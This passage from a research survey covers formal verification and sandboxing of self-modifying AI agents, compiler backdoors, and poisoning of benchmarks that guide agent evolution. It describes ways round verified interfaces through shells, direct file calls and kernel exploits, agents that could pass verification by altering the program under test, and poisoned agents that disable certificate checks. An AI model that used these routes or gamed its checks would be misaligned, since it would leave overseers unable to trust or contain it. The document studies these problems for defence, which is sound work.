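Other pipelines produce proofs that guarantee less than this one. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the models were following instructions. Still, anyone who read only the acceptance rate would have badly overestimated what the proofs guaranteed.

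A meaningful link to the specification isn't enough either. Vempaty and colleagues built a second pipeline that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, and 11–15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

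### Effects outside the verified interface

The soundness theorem is about events in a transition system. Applying it to real files also requires assuming that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. They don't prove it, but they recommend a sandbox to support it.

PocketFlow doesn't provide effect exclusivity by itself. According to Pocket Flow's *Chapter 2*, a node typically has three methods, which prepare its input, do its main work and handle the result. These are ordinary Python methods, so any of them could call `open("/etc/passwd")` directly. That call would bypass the verified loop, so the theorem would remain true even though the agent had read the file.

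The guarantee is also stronger when the interface is narrower. If the model can access files only through a read action that takes a path, the policy can check every path. But if the allowed tools include a general shell, the model can run `cat /etc/passwd` and print the file, because the tool rule checks only the tool's name. To prevent this, the policy would have to predict what an arbitrary shell command does, which is impossible in general by Rice's theorem. The guarantee is then only as strong as whatever confines the shell.

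Most coding agents have a shell, and the operating system usually confines it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that Claude Code uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to limit shell commands' access to files and the network, and that any program a command starts inherits these limits. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that the file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with open network access could send out secret keys, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

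Such a sandbox enforces the workspace rule more strongly than PocketFlow's proof does, because the operating system resolves each path itself, so the agent can't use ".." to leave the workspace. It is weaker for finer rules. For example, a proxy that approves a domain can't distinguish a legitimate request from a leak unless it also examines what the agent sends. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's account of its sandboxes, mentions that the company had overlooked its own file service as a route for leaking data.

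A monitor can recover a narrow list of actions from a general shell by observing what each command does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. It translates these requests into eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, then keeps or discards the changes according to a policy written in Lean. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until the policy allows them.

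In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and tries to upload it again. Both upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the copy has made the report confidential. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

Tether's proofs cover the policy, but not the translation from system requests to abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues only tested the translation on randomly generated workflows, so a missed case could still let a leak through. Some attacks are also out of scope, such as those through a database or background service that Tether can't trace, although the policy can block all contact with such services.

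Because Tether lies outside the scaffold, like the Infinity Machine's fixed kernel, a self-modifying agent can rewrite its scaffold without invalidating any proof. But Tether can enforce only rules about effects it can observe. For example, a trusted program would have to record whether a person approved a particular draft before Tether could enforce a rule requiring that approval.

### What lies beneath the proof

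Several unproved layers lie between the theorem and the disk. The nearest is Dafny. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that bugs found in both undermine their guarantees. They built verified replacements, but only for a part of the language whose types are limited to integers, booleans, strings and arrays. The PocketFlow proof also uses sequences and custom datatypes. Their compiler also produces machine code, via a language called CakeML, rather than Python.

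The next part is the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`. The proof covers every value of that type, but Python doesn't stop a program from passing a value of another type. The conversion code is short enough for a person to review, and an agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

Below that are the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor. The transition system leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the proof doesn't cover failures they cause. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux vulnerability disclosed in April 2026. Its discoverers describe a 732-byte program that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine running any major Linux distribution. An agent that could run such a program could take control of the machine without sending a forbidden action.

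Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests are a useful check on the compiler, but they can't rule out errors in cases they didn't cover.

They also argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which covers every possible action. But its assumptions are less likely to hold in practice with a more capable model, because that model is more likely to find a flaw in Linux or a route around the interface. Given how good models have become at finding software vulnerabilities, this risk matters more than the remaining doubt about the proof.

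### Proving each rewrite again

The proof covers one version of the framework. If the agent rewrites the loop, I becomes a new system I′, and the start, step and policy conditions have to hold for I′ with the same policy. Sometimes the old proof will still work, and Dafny will confirm this in seconds. Otherwise, the agent has to repair the proof or abandon the rewrite.

The agent also has to make its changes in the Dafny source, not the compiled Python, because a change made directly to the Python would have no proof. The company should therefore compile each accepted version itself and make the result read-only.

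A rough estimate of the cost for 80 rewrites, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, assumes that each one needs a complete run of the pipeline:

80 × 1.6 million = 128 million tokens

80 × 3.4 million = 272 million tokens

The cost depends on how many of these are input tokens, which are cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so 80 runs would cost between $640 and $6,800. The newer Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less, so with four input tokens for every output token, the total would be about $920 to $1,960.

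Testing the agents costs more. Zhang and colleagues' run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates about $13,000 for a comparable run with newer models. On these assumptions, the proofs would add 7–15% to the cost of the cheaper run. Checking them would add little time, since Dafny would need at most about 33 minutes for a scaffold with ten paths (2.5 seconds × 10 × 80).

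The estimate could be too high, because the pipeline wouldn't need to write the policy again for each version. It could also be too low, because PocketFlow is tiny and a scaffold with dozens of kinds of action would need many more proof cases. Moon and Varshney haven't tried the pipeline on a large framework, and they name this as the next test.

Useful rewrites often change the interface, which is a bigger difficulty. The edits behind the three best agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* include new tools for extracting and editing code, changes to the core logic, and new shell tools. A tool that extracts a passage from a file can use the existing read action, so the policy needn't change, but a shell tool creates effects that the policy doesn't describe. The agent must not decide the new rule itself, so a person has to write it or refuse the tool.

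The company therefore has to keep control of the policy Π_I, the list of actions and events, the theorem statement, and the code that performs outside effects. The agent can write the loop, the invariant and the proof. In principle, it could also write the abstract system M and the relations R and Q. The theorem's conclusion involves only I's events and Π_I, so a bad choice of M, R or Q would make the proof fail but couldn't make a forbidden read acceptable. Moon and Varshney are more cautious and count the relations as part of the trusted base.

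The list of events needs the most protection. Suppose the agent adds a faster way of loading files and doesn't record these loads as reads. The read rule would still hold for every recorded read, just as the tool rule held for an empty list, but the agent could load the payroll file.

Dafny offers a partial defence, because ordinary Dafny code can't open a file without calling an external method written in another language. The company could attach preconditions to a fixed set of such methods, as in Kamran and colleagues' system, and reject any source that declares a new one. Dafny would then enforce effect exclusivity for everything the agent writes in Dafny. The sandbox would still have to confine the external methods and any program they start.

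## SEVerA and Haven: checking agent code as it is written

Moon and Varshney proved one existing framework safe, while SEVerA (Self-Evolving Verified Agents) makes proof part of the search for better agents. A language model writes candidate agent programs in Dafny, and the system discards any that Dafny can't verify before tuning or using the rest. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose SEVerA as a replacement for self-improving systems that select programs only by their scores.

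### The best score among provable programs

SEVerA looks for an agent program f that solves a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise Σ R(x, y, f(x)) over the examples (x, y) in D

subject to: for every input x, Φ(x) ⟹ Ψ(x, f(x))

D is a set of training examples, each with an input x and a reference answer y, and R scores the agent's answer. People write both Φ, the assumptions the agent may make about its input, and Ψ, the conditions its output must meet. Only the first line applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

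SEVerA handles the two lines separately, in three stages:

1. **Search.** A model called the planner defines the model calls that the agent will make and writes a program around them. (The latest version of the paper counts these as two stages.)
2. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove the constraint. If it fails, the planner receives the error messages and tries again.
3. **Learning.** The system tunes the weights of the models inside the agent, where it has access to them. It then scores the agent on D and shows the planner the examples that went wrong.

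After a fixed number of attempts (ten in the experiments), SEVerA returns the verified program with the highest score. If no program passed verification, it returns nothing.

### The guarded model call

PocketFlow's proof lets the model return any action at all. SEVerA instead wraps each model call in code that restricts what can come out of it. In simplified form, the wrapper looks like this:

```
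def guarded_call(x):
    feedback = ""
    for i in range(5):
        answer = model(prompt(x, feedback))
        if contract_holds(x, answer):
            return answer
        feedback = failed_conditions(x, answer)
    return fallback(x, answer)
```

The planner writes the contract, the code that builds the prompt, and the fallback, which is an ordinary program that calls no model.

In one experiment, the agent receives a Dafny program and must add hints, such as loop invariants, until the program verifies. The agent could easily cheat by changing the program itself, so the contract requires `noDiff(program, answer)`, which is true if the two programs are identical apart from the hints.

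The wrapper asks the model for an answer and tests it against the contract. The contract contains no "for every" or "there exists", so the test can evaluate it exactly for any answer. If the answer fails, the wrapper adds the failed conditions to the next prompt. After five failures, the fallback returns the original program unchanged. Dafny can prove that the fallback meets the contract because the company has supplied the axiom that every program is the same as itself.

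### Why new weights can't break the guarantee

Let g_θ be a guarded call whose model has weights θ. If Φ and Ψ now stand for that call's own contract, the guarantee is

for every θ and every x: Φ(x) ⟹ Ψ(x, g_θ(x))

The wrapper can return from only two places. If it returns from inside the loop, the answer has just passed the test, so Ψ holds. If it returns the fallback's answer, Ψ holds because Dafny has proved it for every permitted input. Neither case depends on the weights θ. Dafny verifies the rest of the agent using only the contracts, so that proof doesn't depend on θ either. Both results therefore still hold after someone tunes or replaces the model.

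A curve-fitting task shows how this works. The agent must recover an unknown function from noisy data, and the user knows that, for x ≥ 0,

f(x) ≥ x^0.8 if x ≤ 1, and f(x) ≥ √x if x ≥ 1

The planner proposed f(x) = a·x^d. Two small neural networks set a and d, and guarded calls keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network's output falls outside its range, the fallback replaces it with the nearest limit.

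For x ≤ 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so d ≤ 0.8 implies x^d ≥ x^0.8. For x ≥ 1, d ≥ 0.5 implies x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying by a ≥ 1 preserves both inequalities. The bounds therefore hold whatever the networks return, and training can search freely for the best fit. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true function √(1.23x).

SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 such tasks. The programs from PySR, an established curve-fitting tool, broke the known bounds on test data in 22 of the 35.

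Tuning still matters, because a model that never met its contract would leave all the work to the fallback. SEVerA's training score is roughly

log R + log C

where C is the share of the model's sampled answers that meet the contract. The logarithms heavily penalise a low value of either.

### Results

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on three other kinds of task. In the first, the agent adds hints to Dafny programs. In the second, GSM-Symbolic, it answers school word problems with a formula, and the contract requires only that the formula be well formed. In the third, τ²-bench, it handles simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and every tool call must follow the company's policy.

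| Tasks solved | Model alone | Earlier system | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 68.7% | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% |
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% | 44.7% | not tested | 66.0% |
| τ²-bench shop | 11.3% | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2% | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

The Dafny tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. SEVerA had no violations on any task. Without constraints, it broke the rules in 7.9% of cases on DafnyBench and 25.5% on the airline tasks. The theorem predicts zero violations, so the success rates are more informative.

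GSM-Symbolic was the only benchmark on which SEVerA tuned a language model's weights. Tuning raised the score from 53.2% to 66.0%, still without violations. Training only on the contract raised it to 55.3%, a gain of just one of the 47 test problems, and training only on correct answers raised it to 61.7%.

### Why the constraints raised the scores

DafnyBench gives the best evidence that constraints help, because its test set has about 700 programs. Without constraints, 84.8% of the agent's answers verified, but some did so only because the agent had altered the program, and just 79.2% verified with the program intact. An agent that must prove it leaves the program unchanged can succeed only by finding hints that make the original program verify.

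Feedback inside the guarded call also helped. On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA solved 88.8% of the tasks when the wrapper retried without giving the model feedback on what had failed, and 97.0% with that feedback.

Banerjee and colleagues also credit components that the planner designed for particular errors, such as a series of three for repairing badly formed formulas, but the example agents they print don't support this. In the agent for word problems, the first guarded call guarantees a well-formed formula, so the later test never finds a bad one and none of the three repair components can run. Likewise, the Dafny agent's component for altered programs and the airline agent's component for policy violations can never run. Any repair of these errors must happen inside the guarded call's loop.

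On the customer-service tasks, following the policy is part of succeeding. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), each task in the benchmark's first version has a single correct outcome under the policy. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) states that an agent passes an airline or shop task only if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer everything necessary. An agent that issued a forbidden refund would therefore usually fail the task, so blocking the refund gives it another chance to pass.

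The airline result is weak evidence. The scores of 52.6% and 44.7% correspond to 20 and 17 of the 38 test tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The planner in the unconstrained version also never received the policy, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of having to prove compliance. A planner that had read the policy but didn't need a proof might have done almost as well.

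There is also a theoretical argument that constraints needn't lower the score. Wrapping the best unguarded model in a guarded call with contract Ψ keeps the answers that satisfy Ψ and replaces the rest. If compliant answers always score higher than violations, the replacements can only raise the score. That condition is reasonable for Dafny hints, but it would fail for a service agent scored on customer satisfaction, since customers may prefer an agent that bends the refund rules. The argument also shows only that a good program exists, and the planner may not find it.

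High scores don't require SEVerA's method, either. *DafnyProver*, a newer system that repairs code using the verifier's error messages, reaches 92.7% on DafnyBench.

### What SEVerA takes on trust

SEVerA's constraints apply to what the agent program returns, and SEVerA doesn't isolate that program from the operating system. The airline agent returns a list of tool calls, which other code executes. The proof shows that the list follows the policy, but doesn't cover what a tool does when it runs.

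SEVerA also assumes that its axioms are true and that every library function finishes, has no side effects and meets its human-written contract. Like PocketFlow, it relies on Dafny's translation into Python.

For customer service, the trusted base includes a policy checker called Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Agent-C has a small language for rules about the order of tool calls, and a solver that tests each proposed call against the record of earlier ones. One rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer's ID and that ID matches the order's owner. The company in the running example could write a similar rule to require approval of a draft before the agent emails it.

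These rules can also fail to enforce the policy they formalize. The shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`, without checking whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this, an agent could send the money to a stranger's card and the violation rate would still be zero.

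A fallback can also satisfy its contract without being useful. For word problems, the fallback answers "0", which is a well-formed formula but solved none of the test problems. For customer service, it transfers the customer to a person, which by axiom always complies with the policy. The airline agent used its fallback in 21.6% of cases. The agent's prompt allows transfers only after a genuine attempt to help, but the formal policy allows them at any time. A company might reasonably accept this if it counts the staff time as part of the agent's cost.

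### Haven: finding what a tool's code can do

Haven, a prototype from Brown University, examines the tools that SEVerA accepts without checking. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing a file. Its code does write the file, but it also sends usage data over the network, which could be a serious leak if the user is working on confidential code.

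Haven first uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analyser follows every path through the tool's code and lists the tool's effects, such as writing files or sending data. It recognises these effects by the library functions that cause them. The user's program receives the list and can refuse to call a tool with a forbidden effect.

Like a skill's manifest of capabilities, the list is too coarse for a rule like "write only in the workspace", because it doesn't include the path, which arrives only when someone calls the tool. Haven therefore asks the tool's developer to replace each ordinary write with a sandboxed one:

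```
sandbox::write(path, content, config)
```

This function refuses any path that the configuration doesn't allow. The user's program supplies a new configuration with every call, so the rules can depend on the task. For example, a user can let the agent edit `.bashrc` (a file of commands that run whenever a shell starts) for one request only.

Developers may forget a sandbox or pass it the wrong configuration, so a second analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandboxed function and that no instruction in the tool could alter the configuration before it reaches that function. Haven rejects a tool with an unprotected effect unless the user's policy allows that effect without restrictions.

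The analyser can't inspect a program that the tool starts, such as a shell command. Haven runs such programs under `try`, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues developed in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* to control software whose code is hard to inspect. Like Tether, `try` holds back changes to files, and Haven checks those changes against the policy when the program ends.

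### How well Haven works

Adam and colleagues recorded Claude models using a set of programming tools, then replayed the sessions under four kinds of protection. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the harmful versions, the model saves a secret key in the wrong directory, a tool secretly reports on confidential code, or the agent publishes a secret key on GitHub.

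| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Analysis of effects only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Haven: analysis and sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a harmless session because the user wanted to change `.bashrc`, which its rules always forbid. The analysis on its own also blocked the session because it couldn't determine where the tool would write.

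Six sessions chosen by Haven's designers show that the approach can work, but not how often it fails. The experiment also assumed that the right policy for each request was already available, including whether a file contained a secret. In practice, choosing that policy may be harder than enforcing it.

Haven still rejects some harmless actions. Its network rules are based on domain names, so they can't let an agent read posts on a website while forbidding it to publish one.

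Haven can also miss effects. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust and builds on the analyser Paralegal. Adam, Zech and colleagues (2025) say in *Paralegal* that the analyser captures every dependency between values only if the program avoids Rust's unsafe features, such as calls into code in other languages. Python and JavaScript are harder to analyse because a program can build new code while it runs. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a different static analyser on deliberately vulnerable tool servers. That analyser missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, including one that runs any code it receives, and only running them in a sandbox exposed the problem.

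Choosing a language that is easy to analyse avoids part of this problem. In *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write their actions in a form of Scala whose compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code holds.

If the tools run on someone else's server, the user also needs evidence that the server is running the code that Haven analysed, and providing that evidence requires special hardware. A company with a self-modifying agent can avoid this requirement by running the analysis itself after every rewrite.

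### The faulty rewrite under each system

SEVerA, used as designed, would not have caught version 2 of `read_file`. SEVerA doesn't check library code, and the function would be in the library with a contract the company wrote for version 1. To catch version 2, the company would have to move `read_file` into the Dafny program, leave only `resolve` and `open` in the library, and require a proof that loc(p) is under `/work` before the program can call `open(p)`. Dafny would then accept version 1 and reject version 2.

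Even then, `resolve` wouldn't quite fit SEVerA's assumptions, because its answer can change when someone changes a link.

The agent would have to write its tools in a small subset of Dafny with only numbers, text, true/false values and lists. In return, version 1 would need no extra checks when it runs.

Haven would reject version 2, but it would reject version 1 as well. Both call `open` directly, and Haven doesn't work out that version 1's own check makes the call safe. The agent would have to write a version 5 (shown here in Python, although the prototype would need it in Rust):

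```
def read_file(path, config):
    return sandbox.read(path, config)
```

This requires the agent to pass one extra argument, which takes less work than a proof. The tool also contains no path check that the agent could remove. If the agent replaced `sandbox.read` with `open` to save time, or made up its own configuration, the analysis would reject the new version.

The sandbox function still has to resolve each path before comparing it with `/work`. If it had the same bug as version 2, every tool that uses it would too. The company can reduce this risk by proving the function correct in Dafny. The function is about as short as version 1, and the agent never needs to edit it, so one proof would cover every later rewrite of the tools.

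## Thompson's compiler and poisoned self-modifying agents

Any proof about a scaffold's source code, such as PocketFlow's, relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can insert malicious code into a program without leaving a trace in any source file.

### A backdoor with clean source

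Thompson's example is the Unix C compiler. The compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. The binary (the compiled program) can therefore contain information that is no longer in the source.

Thompson begins with a harmless case. A programmer wants the compiler to accept `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. She writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it, and installs the new binary. She can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later binary contains the 11, even though it no longer appears in the source.

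An attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes the compiled version accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result. This is possible because a program can contain a complete description of its own text.
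3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who now recompiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which again adds the secret password to the login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe to use. Proofs about source code have the same limit. An attacker could still log in even if a correct proof showed that the login program's source accepts only the right password. A comparison of source and machine code, like the one Sewell and colleagues made for seL4, would expose an extra password, provided the attacker hadn't also corrupted the comparison tools. A compiler whose correctness proof covers its own binary would also help.

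The attack works on modern compilers too. In a University of Oslo thesis, Skrimstad built a self-replicating version for the Go compiler and discussed two real compiler attacks, XcodeGhost and W32/Induc.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such hidden code from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let c(s, K) be the binary that compiler K produces from source s. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source, and its supplier says that A comes from compiling s with an earlier build of s. The tester picks an unrelated compiler T and compiles twice:

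S₁ = c(s, T)

S₂ = c(s, S₁)

The tester then checks whether S₂ and A are identical to the last bit.

S₁ and A will usually differ, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if T works correctly and A is not poisoned, both do what s describes. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers translate it differently, but both versions print the same answer. A compiler's output is a binary, so compiling s with S₁ must produce the same binary that the supplier got, which is A.

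If the two match, A is cleared, because the suspect compiler played no part in making S₂. Anything hidden in A would also have to be in S₂, and it could only have got there through T, so the attacker would have had to plant exactly the same hidden code in T beforehand. That is hard because the tester can choose T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one. T may be slow and may even contain other malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test.

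Wheeler proved the argument with an automatic theorem prover and tried the test on four compilers. One was a Lisp compiler with a backdoor of Thompson's kind, which the test detected. The largest was GCC 3.0.4, for which he used an Intel compiler as T. The result matched bit for bit, but only after a long search for the causes of harmless differences. GCC's binary contained the name of the directory in which Wheeler had built it, and the build process, contrary to the manual, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling everything.

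These difficulties show why the test requires repeatable builds, in which the same compiler always produces the same binary from the same source. Without repeatability, a match would still show that the compiler isn't poisoned, but unpoisoned compilers would fail the test too, so a failure would be little evidence of poisoning.

A match also shows only that the source describes the binary, so someone still has to read the source. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. The test typically wouldn't detect such behaviour.

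### An agent that reimplements itself

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, ran an experiment that closely resembles Wheeler's two compilations, with coding agents in place of compilers. A language model wrote a 926-word specification s of a simple coding agent, covering its command-line options, its tool loop and its handling of errors. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, implemented it as a single Python file. The resulting agent then received the same specification and the same one-line request, and implemented itself:

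agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification, and both satisfied it without any manual edits.

Monperrus concludes that people should review the specification and can treat the code as disposable. Thompson's argument is a good reason not to treat code as disposable. Monperrus warns that a corrupted model, model connection or machine could pass a hidden flaw to every generation of the agent. He recommends using a fixed model version and logging each run in full. Logs help an investigator afterwards, but someone who reads only the specification wouldn't see the flaw.

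A backdoor is hard to hide in the scaffold. Wheeler points out that a program run directly from its source has no separate binary to hide anything in, and many scaffolds are Python programs of this kind. It is much easier to hide a backdoor in the model's weights, because nobody can read them as a program. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training data and training program, so "recompiling" them would mean training the model again.

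### Repeatable output from a language model

Bit-for-bit comparison doesn't work with a language model as people normally use it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. All the programs were correct and differed only in things like variable names, layout and comments, but even one renamed variable makes the comparison fail.

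Much of the remaining variation comes from the server, which processes several users' requests together. The number of requests in the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds each sum, a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change the word the model produces.

Engineers can remove this variation, though doing so reduces speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method from Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small open model but processed about 61.5% fewer words per second. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the size of the group, which lets the server keep its standard code.

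Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang. With the model Gemma3-4B, every configuration they tried gave some mismatches. They then built their own server and wrote machine-checked proofs that the same prompt and settings always give the same output. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

A company that runs an open model on its own hardware could therefore have repeatable output today, while one that calls a model over the internet depends on the provider for that. Recording the model's replies and playing them back would also make a build repeatable, but it would reproduce any backdoor too.

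Wheeler's test wouldn't work for Monperrus's agents even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The test needs a source that fully determines what the compiler produces, but a 926-word specification leaves many choices open. Two honest agents built from it may prompt the model differently, and the model may then write different code for each, in which case they would fail the test.

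Wheeler allows an inexact comparison if the tester can show that the differences don't change the program's behaviour, but he warns that this can be extremely difficult when an attacker is involved. Monperrus, in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, uses a much weaker standard, under which two agents are equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. Thompson's login program would meet this standard unless one of the tests used the secret password.

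### A second model may not be independent

A second model is easy to find, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five kinds of coding agent, running 23 models, write the same missile-defence program in three languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

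Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed.

These failures were unintentional, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Two companies' models are unlikely to contain the same secret password by chance, but they may well share an insecure programming habit because both were trained on much of the same public code. That possibility limits proposals like the one in *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025), which would have several independent models validate generated code.

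A second model helps even less if the harmful influence comes from material that both models receive. In Wheeler's terms, the flaw is then in the source code, and a clean compiler will reproduce it in the compiled program.

### Poisoned benchmarks

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno examined what happens if an attacker supplies the benchmark that guides an agent's self-modifications. The attacker can't edit the agent's code or the model, but aims to make later versions of the agent write insecure code for ordinary users.

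In the main example, a poisoned benchmark rewarded solutions that skipped certificate checks, while an otherwise identical clean benchmark did not. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it normally checks the site's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. A program that skips the check still works, but someone on the network can impersonate the server and read or change the data.

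Roesner and Kohno let three agents evolve on these benchmarks: the Darwin Gödel Machine for 12 generations, SICA for 4 and Hyperagents for 5. They then gave each evolved agent ten neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks involved fetching data from ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped it, with one number for each run.

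| Agent | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not tested |
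| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

There were only one or two runs of each kind, but the difference between 30 and 0 is far too large to be chance. The contaminated agents also skipped the check in tasks where the connection was a minor detail, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. They did so in at least 10 of 15 such solutions, and usually in nearly all of them.

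### Where the attack failed

Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's standard prompt to carry out their attack. In early trials with that prompt, which is meant to produce general improvements to the agent, the system created none of the tools that the attack depends on. They therefore changed the prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable pieces of code. A real attacker couldn't have done this, so the study contains no successful attack on the unmodified system.

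Even with the altered prompt, two of the three models produced only secure solutions. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but the agent never used that tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that kept the check on by default.

The same model, Sonnet 4.5, gave in completely in SICA and Hyperagents. In SICA, it added an instruction to provide a way to disable the check "when needed", and then disabled the check on every neutral task. Both systems have open-ended prompts that don't discourage changes aimed at one benchmark. This may explain the difference, but the study didn't vary prompts and models separately. In any case, a model's good behaviour in one scaffold is weak evidence about its behaviour in another, which supports Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' case for auditing scaffolds.

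Poisoning an agent is also less reliable than corrupting a compiler. Roesner and Kohno started with five kinds of flaw. They dropped three after early trials, and a fourth, a hidden backdoor, mostly failed. They later got partial results with two others, one of which was skipping the check on the digital signature that shows whether data is genuine. That flaw appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 of 48 from SICA and 35 of 48 from Hyperagents. Every task in the poisoned benchmarks was poisoned, so it is unknown whether a few such tasks in a large, otherwise clean benchmark would be enough.

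### Contamination that survives clean evolution

Next, Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated version of each agent evolve further on other benchmarks. The table again shows how many of 30 neutral solutions skipped the certificate check.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the poisoned benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
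| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark designed to undo this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison had much effect. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the insecure tool alongside a new, secure one.

The habit persists for a simpler reason than Thompson's backdoor, which his compiler actively reinserts. The bad instruction or tool stays in the scaffold because the clean benchmark doesn't reward removing it. Secure and insecure programs fetch the same page from an honest server, so they get the same score.

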